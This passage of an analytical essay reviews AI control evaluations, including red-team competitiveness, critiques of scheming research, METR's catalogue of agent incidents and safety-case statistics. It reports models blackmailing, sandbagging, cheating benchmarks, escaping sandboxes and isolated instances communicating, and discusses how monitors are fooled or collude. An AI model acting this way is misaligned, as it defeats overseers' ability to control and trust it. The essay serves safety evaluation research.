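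The red team also doesn't have to find every attack. If 20 plans look equally promising in advance and the safeguards stop 19 of them, a model that can't tell which one would work has a 5% chance of choosing it on its first attempt, and the company may catch the model if it chooses any of the others. If the red team has tried 19 plans without success, the twentieth will probably fail too, as long as the safeguards don't depend on the details of the plans already tried.

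That last condition is easy to violate. A blue team that fixes each weakness as the red team reports it may end up with 19 separate patches and no general defence. Balesni and colleagues suggest limiting what the blue team learns about successful attacks, so that it has to build a broader defence. Evaluators can also reserve some attacks for a final test.

All of this makes competitiveness plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. Balesni et al. know of no reliable way to show that the red team is more capable than the model, and they add that this condition may be impossible to satisfy for sufficiently capable systems. It is hard to show because a failed attack looks much the same whether the safeguards are strong or the red team is weak. Evaluators could plant a known weakness and see whether the red team finds it, but, as with test cases for auditors, the result would apply only to the kinds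 of weakness that people thought of planting.

To give red-teamers a reason to find flaws that could delay a release, Balesni and colleagues suggest paying them more for bigger flaws, choosing people without shares in the company, and bringing in outsiders such as government institutes. They regard the incentives as an open problem.

The hardest case is a model whose abilities differ in kind from those of people. It might be no better than a human expert overall and still have one attack method that nobody on the red team would consider. Evaluators could approximate this case by giving the red team, but not the blue team, help from specialists with unusual methods. If the safeguards stop unfamiliar human attacks, that is some evidence, though not very strong, that they would stop unfamiliar attacks by a model.

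### How much depends on the instructions

A red team's results also depend on what its members are told to do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some organisers supplied complete examples of attacks, while others supplied none.

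They then measured the effect on an AI attacker. They rewrote each of five sets of instructions from real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same attacker produced 100 attack prompts from each version and used them against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions also did better than medium ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a frontier model as both attacker and target. They conclude that red-teaming results are uninterpretable unless the evaluators also publish the instructions.

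These attacks tried to get harmful text out of a chatbot. The red-team model in a control evaluation has to complete a harmful task covertly while doing legitimate work, so the same patterns may not carry over, but it would be surprising if wording had no effect on how that model behaves.

Control evaluators can answer this criticism better than most because they are looking for the worst result across the red team's strategies, so they can try many sets of instructions and keep the most damaging. But if they test each set on a small sample, the highest measured success rate will tend to be too high. If 45 sets all had a true success rate of 25%, and evaluators ran 100 attacks with each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 35%. Evaluators should therefore test the chosen set again on new attacks before reporting its success rate.

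### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticize research on scheming more broadly, comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. They seldom asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

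The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

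Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study scheming rely too much on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and overstate what their results show. In one study of chess-playing models, for example, the definition of cheating included cases where a model simply made an unexpected move, which they note could just have been a bad one. They also discuss a widely cited study of sandbagging in which researchers instructed or trained models to underperform. Its results are compatible with the much less worrying explanation that models tend to follow instructions.

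They make a similar point about Anthropic's experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. The researchers had written the scenario to leave the model few other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explains in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that when a model tried to email the chief executive instead, the researchers added to the scenario that he was on a plane and out of reach.

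Lynch replies that the model could always have accepted being replaced, and that the purpose was to show people what the risk looks like. His colleague Evan Hubinger says the researchers made it very clear that they were stress-testing the models, not observing normal use. Ryan Greenblatt objects to having his own work grouped with weaker studies, and Transformer notes that the critics had credited one of his papers with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, thinks the criticisms apply less broadly than a quick reading suggests. He would like machine learning researchers to have more training in experimental design, but he also thinks the field will still need faster, less rigorous exploration.

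Much of the criticism is about whether a model would choose to attack, whereas control evaluators measure what it can do when it tries. They want the red-team model to follow the instruction to attack, so the objection that it is "only following instructions" doesn't undermine the result.

The demand for control conditions does apply, because an ordinary agent sometimes deletes the wrong file or introduces a vulnerability by mistake. Evaluators should run the agent on the same tasks without the hostile instruction and measure how often harm occurs. Otherwise, they may count accidents as successful attacks. A few transcripts of successful attacks show that an attack is possible, but evaluators need a success rate to calculate safety.

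The call for a clearer theory is harder to answer. A control evaluator who assumes that the adversary chooses its best strategy has a precise theory, but only of an ideal attacker. The theory gives little information about the mistakes a real schemer would make. That is acceptable when the evaluator wants a worst-case bound, but it doesn't help them predict how a real schemer would act.

### Watching the original model instead

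Evaluators can also give an unmodified model a tempting opportunity to do harm and see whether it does. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), also at the AI Security Institute, tried this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* on four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks such as generating training data that would make a model less inclined to protect itself. The assistant could sabotage the work by doing it badly. In some scenarios, the research would change the model doing it, which might give that model a motive for sabotage. Another language model played the user and made up the computer's responses.

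Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had given reasonable grounds for suboptimal work. The newer Claude models often refused to help with research they considered inappropriate, but did so openly.

The models may have recognised the test, which is one reason for caution. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its full reasoning. The model running the scenario could also go back and try again when the tested model voiced suspicion, so the final versions contain less suspicion.

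Souly and colleagues tried to find out how models were recognizing the test. They took ordinary tasks from their own institute's use of a coding assistant, ran them through the simulation, and asked models to tell the simulated records from the real ones. The best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models could distinguish simulated sabotage scenarios from real records much more easily, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive.

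So the remaining clue that this was a test was mostly the task itself. That may weaken the test less than it seems, because a model doing equally sensitive work in a real deployment might also suspect a test. If that suspicion made it behave well in both settings, the test would have predicted its behaviour correctly. But a scheming model might find other clues in deployment that the simulation lacked.

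Summerfield and colleagues dispute the phrase "evaluation awareness". They argue that a model that can sort transcripts into tests and real use doesn't necessarily know when it is in a test, just as an image classifier that can sort indoor photos from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. They have a point about the wording, but the important thing for safety is whether a model behaves differently in a test, and it could do that without anything we would call awareness.

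Even a model that couldn't recognise a test might not attack when given the opportunity. Balesni and colleagues point out that it might believe the opportunity is real but decide it isn't worth the risk of getting caught, or it might attack on only one occasion in 10,000. If it attacked that rarely, there would be less than a 10% chance of seeing even one attack in 1,000 tests.

A control evaluation largely avoids these problems because its red-team model attacks on instruction. The results can still mislead when the safeguards include an untrusted monitor, such as a copy of the agent, that can tell the red team's backdoors from a real schemer's. The monitor could report every red-team backdoor and ignore the schemer's, so its high measured detection rate would not show how well it catches real attacks. With such a monitor, evaluators have to either make red-team attacks resemble real ones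 or assume that the monitor colludes.

### What agents have done so far

Misbehaviour outside such tests offers another comparison. METR collected cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, as part of a *Frontier Risk Report* covering February and March 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which the organisation keeps updating, lists 44 so far:

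- 18 came from METR's own capability evaluations.
- 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them published by Anthropic, and METR believes most of these occurred in real use.
- Two came anonymously from companies that took part in the assessment.

METR scored each of the 44 incidents for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if companies had applied it.

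Most of this seems to come from agents trying to finish a task or get a better score. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its evaluations and included only those it considered most interesting. As far as investigators could tell, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also trying to pass a benchmark.

It would be tempting to conclude that scheming is an unrealistic worry. But a competent schemer would try to keep out of such a collection. METR relies mainly on public reports and can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't disclose or didn't notice. Suppose we would expect a record like this one 95% of the time if no model were scheming, and 80% of the time if a few were scheming carefully. Someone who began with a 10% belief that some models were scheming should then lower it only to about 8.6%. (All these percentages are invented.)

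The incidents don't confirm predictions about schemers either. They show that agents will break rules and sometimes cover their tracks to complete a task, which is very different from pursuing a hidden goal across many tasks. An agent that cheats to pass a test has no particular reason to cheat where it gains nothing, whereas a schemer might work honestly for months and then attack once. A control evaluator's prediction is about the harm a scheming model could do, and the behaviour of models that aren't scheming can't directly test it.

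Known incidents of AI misbehavior can reveal a weak red team. If an agent has escaped from a sandbox merely to improve its score, a red team using the same model should be able to do at least as much when it tries to cause harm. Evaluators could recreate the known incidents and check that their red team can do what the agents did. This is a minimum standard, because an agent that made little effort to hide its actions has not shown how well it could hide them.

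The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, including the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data. They could also ask whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, which is the question closest to what a control evaluator wants to know.

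### Is scheming the main danger?

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) objects to the choice of adversary. Control researchers mostly study the first AI systems that are useful enough to transform research and capable enough to be dangerous, but Wentworth thinks most of the catastrophic risk comes from the much stronger systems that follow. The main job of the early systems is to help work out how to align those successors. He expects this to fail more often through "slop", work that looks good but doesn't solve the hard problems, than through scheming.

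To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose early systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and later ones 80%. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Halving the early risk raises it to 19%, while halving the later risk raises it to 54%. If both take the same effort, halving the later risk is far more worthwhile.

Wentworth is objecting to how people divide their effort, and a control evaluation could be accurate even if he is right. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* also makes a limited claim. It argues that companies could control early transformative systems without fundamental breakthroughs, and that this would substantially reduce the risk from models that deliberately subvert their safeguards.

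The two risks may also be linked. A scheming early model could sabotage the research meant to make its successors safe, so controlling it could also reduce the later risk. The size of this benefit depends on how likely early models are to scheme. In a comment on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, a writer who appears to be Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix. The writer adds that Buck Shlegeris expects the opposite and that the two haven't yet debated this.

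Some safeguards would help with both sabotage and slop. For example, an auditor who reruns an experiment and checks its conclusion may catch either. A monitor that looks for signs of hostile intent would miss slop, which is bad work done without such intent. If evaluators use only deliberate saboteurs as the red team, they will credit both safeguards with catching sabotage but won't see that the monitor does nothing about slop.

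### Too strong or too weak

An evaluation underestimates safety if its red team is better than the real model at planning or carrying out attacks, and overestimates it if the red team is weak or unimaginative. The same team can be too strong in one way and too weak in another, for example if it has months to prepare but all its members think of the same few plans.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* gives an example of a red team with too great an advantage. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. If they had, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the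 same.

Judging only from the monitors' failure would underestimate the safety of a model that has to plan in writing, but assuming that monitors see every plan would overestimate safety if the model can plan without writing anything down. Evaluators could run the attack with and without written planning and report both results. The lower safety estimate is the bound until they can show how much the model can plan without writing.

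## How much can a safety decision rest on these results?

A safety case connects an agent's measured safety to the decision about whether to deploy it. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* argues that such cases may be useful both to companies regulating themselves and to governments regulating them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

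A control result is evidence for one claim in the safety case. The writers also have to explain why the evidence supports the claim, which assumptions that step needs, and the ways it could be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that attaches test evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. Most of the assumptions belong in that argument. For example, "the red team failed 300 times" supports "the safeguards work" only if the red team was good enough and the test was sufficiently like deployment.

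### Listing, testing and withdrawing a claim

In the earlier example of two monitors, the coding company had 99% safety if it used both a trusted monitor and a copy of the agent, and 90% if the copy colluded. Suppose it wants to rely on the 99%. It argues that the copies would need to exchange a message to agree on a signal, and that they can't. The entry in its safety case might look like this, with invented details:

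| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Isolation holds: no instance can send a message to another, apart from the code it submits for review |
| Evidence | In 300 separate runs, a red team controlling 20 instances tried to open a channel and never succeeded |
| Assumptions | The test network matches the real one, and the red team searches as well as the agent would |
| Known ways it could fail | Staff add a shared service or change a setting, or the agents search for longer than the red team did |
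| What depends on it | The 99% figure |

Four months into the deployment, the company compares its agents' records with the logs of a storage service it installed after the test, and finds that two instances have been leaving each other notes about software errors. The notes are harmless, but a single one is enough to refute the claim that no instance could send a message. The company withdraws that claim and everything that depends on it. It can now defend a figure of 90%, which means ten times the risk it had accepted.

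Removing the storage service doesn't restore the claim by itself, because an instance could have saved a signal in the codebase while the channel was open. The company would have to rule that out and repeat the test. It should also recheck the code it accepted during those four months, because the copy of the agent helped decide which changes people read.

OpenAI had a similar experience in July, when its supposedly isolated agents found ways to communicate. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published after the incident, concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Its strongest models now continuously try to reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. Isolation failed again in September, when a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI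 strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A safety case based on isolation alone would have had no other safeguard to rely on once the model reached the internet.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a longer example about a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write the robots' software. The researchers withdrew an inherited justification for relying on oversight of the code and raised three challenges to the claim that the company could take the agent down in time: the response may come too long after detection, the agent may become more capable during the period the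 claim covers, and harmful code may already be in robots the company has shipped.

Barrett and colleagues also ask the writers of a safety case to look for simplifications that are strictly false and show that each is true enough for the decision being made. The assumption of perfect auditing is a good candidate for this check. It may be true enough for choosing between two monitors, but a company deciding whether to deploy would need a measured recognition rate.

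### Three hundred trials without a failure

Evaluators can be wrong because they ran too few trials or because they assumed something false. Only the first is sampling error, which statistics can bound.

If the safeguards fail against a proportion *p* of attacks, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

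> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 trials, that gives *p* = 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. When *p* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n* (the rule of three), so 3,000 clean trials give a bound of about 0.1%.

The bound applies only to the adversary and conditions in the test. Kaur gives an extreme case in which harm occurs only in circumstances that are very rare in the test but almost always present in deployment. The test can then show a failure rate near zero while the rate in deployment is close to 100%. Without some argument connecting the two settings, a low failure rate in the test puts no upper limit on harm in deployment.

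To see how much extra trials help, suppose a red team assumes that isolation holds and fails in every trial. The company thinks there is a 5% chance that isolation will fail in deployment, in which case 25% of attacks would succeed. The last column combines both cases, assuming that when isolation holds, attacks succeed as often as the bound allows.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound if isolation holds | Overall risk per attack |
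|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 2.19% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.34% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.26% |

The overall risk stays above 1.25% (5% of 25%) however many trials the company runs. After 3,000 trials, another 27,000 would reduce the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the chance that isolation fails would reduce the risk from 1.34% to 0.72%. The 5% chance that isolation fails is a judgement, and trials that assume isolation can't test it.

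### What counts as a trial

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent, and red-team attacks often aren't. Kaur counts a hundred attacks by one expert, each informed by the last, as a single trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur considers counting each attack as a separate trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse such calculations in their own favour.

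Attacks built from the same plan also tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the same correction as for judges with correlated errors, where *m* is now the number of attacks in each group. If 300 attacks are really 12 plans with 25 variations each, a correlation of just 0.1 makes them equivalent to about 88 independent trials. The upper bound then rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. (Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a full statistical model where grouping matters.)

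Even with the right count, a failed attack is informative only if the red team would have done better against inadequate safeguards. Kaur illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a red-team campaign beats inadequate safeguards 90% of the time and adequate ones 10% of the time, so a failure is nine times as likely if the safeguards are adequate (0.9/0.1). In the second, the campaign beats adequate safeguards 85% of the time, so a failure is only 1.5 times as likely (0.15/0.1), and even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure in the first case. An evaluator could measure how often the red team beats inadequate safeguards by testing it against safeguards that are known to be weak. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build comparable reference cases for capability tests but hardly ever report the results.

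The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a system is unsafe, and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's rule, the evidence must shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 clean trials. If "unsafe" means 0.01%, and "safe" is again half that, it takes about 92,000. Our 300 trials would shift the odds between 1% and 0.5% by a factor of only 4.5, leaving an 18% chance that the system is unsafe. That is a fairly weak basis for a decision, even though the same trials give a bound on the harm rate that looks respectable.

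According to Kaur, when harm is fairly common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. But if evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials and the harm rate is below about one in 70,000, a clean result can't double the odds of safety. Kaur thinks developers should admit this and rely on other kinds of evidence. A control evaluation often avoids the problem, because its red team attacks in every trial and successful attacks may not be rare. It would face the same limit if a developer wanted to claim that only one attack in a million succeeds.

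### The conditions a rating covers

The Redwood researchers who imagined the deployment of 200 million tasks propose that developers specify a design basis for their safeguards, which is the engineering term for the conditions under which a safety rating holds. For an elevator, these conditions include the rated load. The manufacturer has to show that the elevator is safe up to that weight, and the building's owner has to keep within it. Developers would test their safeguards under the worst conditions the design basis allows, and run a new evaluation if the deployment goes outside it.

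For the coding company, a design basis could include these limits (the figures are again invented):

| Condition | Limit | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Task volume | 10,000 changes a week, with 50 audits | At 20,000 changes, the same engineers audit 0.25% instead of 0.5% |
| Memory | Complete wipe after 50 tasks | The agent can continue a plan for longer than any test |
| Communication | None between instances | Attempts are no longer independent, and copies can agree on a signal |
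| False alarms | 0.5% of honest changes | At 1%, the monitor sends about 100 honest changes a week to engineers with time for 50 |

The researchers want to limit both the rate and the total volume of an agent's work. Limiting the rate restricts how much the agent can do while people are still reviewing its earlier actions. Limiting the total matters because an attack that relies on a rare opportunity becomes more attractive as the deployment grows relative to the test. The researchers also want to limit false alarms, partly because annoyed users may adjust the threshold or find ways around the monitor if the agent's honest work looks more suspicious than expected.

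The company can count changes and false alarms every week, so it will know when it exceeds those limits. But it could exceed the limit on communication without finding out, as it did in the example. For limits like that one, the safety case also needs evidence that the company would notice a breach.

Finding the worst conditions is harder than for an elevator, where more weight is always worse. A longer memory helps an agent plan but also gives the overseers more to search. The worst case might therefore be in the middle of the permitted range or depend on several conditions at once, so evaluators would have to test combinations as well as the extremes.

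### Repeating the evaluation as training continues

A safety case may stop applying to a model as its training continues. The Redwood researchers suggest a full control evaluation each time effective training compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) grows fourfold. To leave a margin, the developer would check that the agent isn't close to defeating the safeguards, or that it couldn't defeat them even with some extra help.

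Between full evaluations, the developer would run tests that need very few resources, perhaps after every 25% increase, or about six times for each fourfold increase. These tests only need to correlate with danger well enough to show a bigger jump in ability than expected, in which case the developer would pause training and run a full evaluation. Because the schedule is itself a safeguard, the red team has to consider whether a model could mislead its developer about how much training had taken place.

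Scheduling evaluations to catch warning signs works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that developers can count on this, because a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as its supposed warning sign. Better use of an existing model can also change its abilities without any training. In one test they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. With new supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A schedule based only on training compute would not have triggered a new evaluation after this change.

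OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. In plans that the press reported on December 1, 2026, OpenAI suggested that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The thresholds would depend mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The other evaluations would have to measure those gains.

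### Can an evaluation give a bound at all?

The Redwood researchers thought that well-run control evaluations could probably demonstrate a considerable reduction in risk, even for safeguards that let a research laboratory use AI to become 30 times as productive. Their example was reducing the risk of an AI takeover to 10%, given that the models are scheming. If the chance of scheming were 20%, as in the scenario they imagined, the overall risk would be 2%. That would be much safer than deploying the same models without safeguards, but the risk would still be far higher than aircraft certification allows. The researchers also expected evaluators to need a decent amount of judgement, because no airtight standard existed yet.

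Clymer helped write a detailed control safety case and came away with more doubts. In the Redwood Research post about that work, Clymer puts little faith in any mechanical process for turning a red team's results into an estimate of risk. The right test depends heavily on the safeguards and the attacks. For example, developers who worry about attacks hidden in one kind of file need to create tasks that use that kind of file. Clymer doesn't think it practical to answer every such concern with a decisive experiment.

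Clymer continues to work on safety cases, even though they seem increasingly unlikely to become an effective system of regulation. No other method has helped as consistently in working out how to evaluate safety. The post recommends that every frontier company and relevant government body have at least one person who thinks through the details, or who works closely with someone who does. On this view, the main benefit is that people find weaknesses in their safeguards, which they can do without producing a trustworthy number.

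Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on what a model can do. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right way to bring it out. Fine-tuning doesn't help with a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

A control evaluator could reply that the red team only has to match what the agent could manage under the safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart accept this form of argument when the attackers are human, because they think evaluators who are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses could in principle assess the risk of misuse. They reject the argument for autonomous systems because the model may be much better than any evaluator at using its own abilities.

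The disagreement is mostly about whether a red team can match the model, and no number of failed attacks will settle it. For current agents working under tight restrictions, the Redwood position seems reasonable, as long as the safety case presents the bound as conditional. The objection is much stronger for models that surpass human experts.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

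The company had already done something similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. Like the Redwood schedule, this assumes that results from the smaller runs are useful evidence about the larger one.

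Several of OpenAI's September guidelines deal with problems that can invalidate a control evaluation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' records so that nobody can alter them, tracking whether models recognise tests, and attacking the sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also recommends that several senior managers review each safety case and that any one of them be able to veto the run. Managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

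A veto makes it harder for one enthusiastic manager to get a weak argument accepted, but it doesn't improve the evidence. All the reviewers would still work for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of the finished model. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before its release. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes a central system that authorises research jobs at OpenAI. Every job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case, and the system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to. These links could help the company find work that depended on a claim it later withdrew, though the announcement doesn't describe that use.

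Feakins and colleagues would probably welcome the attention to training. They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model passes its tests. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and testing is only one step. Without that care, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision people have already made. They also object to separate safety cases for each stage, because a choice made in training can affect the risk in deployment.

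### What outsiders can check

An outside evaluator can recalculate the bound from a report alone if it gives the number of trials, the number of failures and how the attacks were grouped. Companies rarely publish this information. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent.

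Kaur thinks the distinctive job of independent evaluators should be to assess whether a test is designed with enough trials, the right conditions, and attacks that the safeguards weren't built to stop. Companies would also register their decision criteria in advance, so they couldn't choose a more flattering standard after seeing the results. For a control evaluation, outsiders would need to see the design basis, the red team's instructions, and its record against weak safeguards. They would also need access to the company's systems to check conditions such as isolation, but the investigation of the July incident showed that the company may limit what they see.

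Third parties can't verify some published figures at all. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time to help establish a common measure of progress, but it calculated the values with internal code. Customers have a related problem. Barrett and colleagues note that a company building on a frontier model could use a safety case for the model itself in its own control argument, but developers don't currently make such safety cases available.

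Some of this could change if the companies agree on common rules. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. thezvi also judges that OpenAI's guidelines, if fully implemented, would greatly improve on current practice but might still not be enough.
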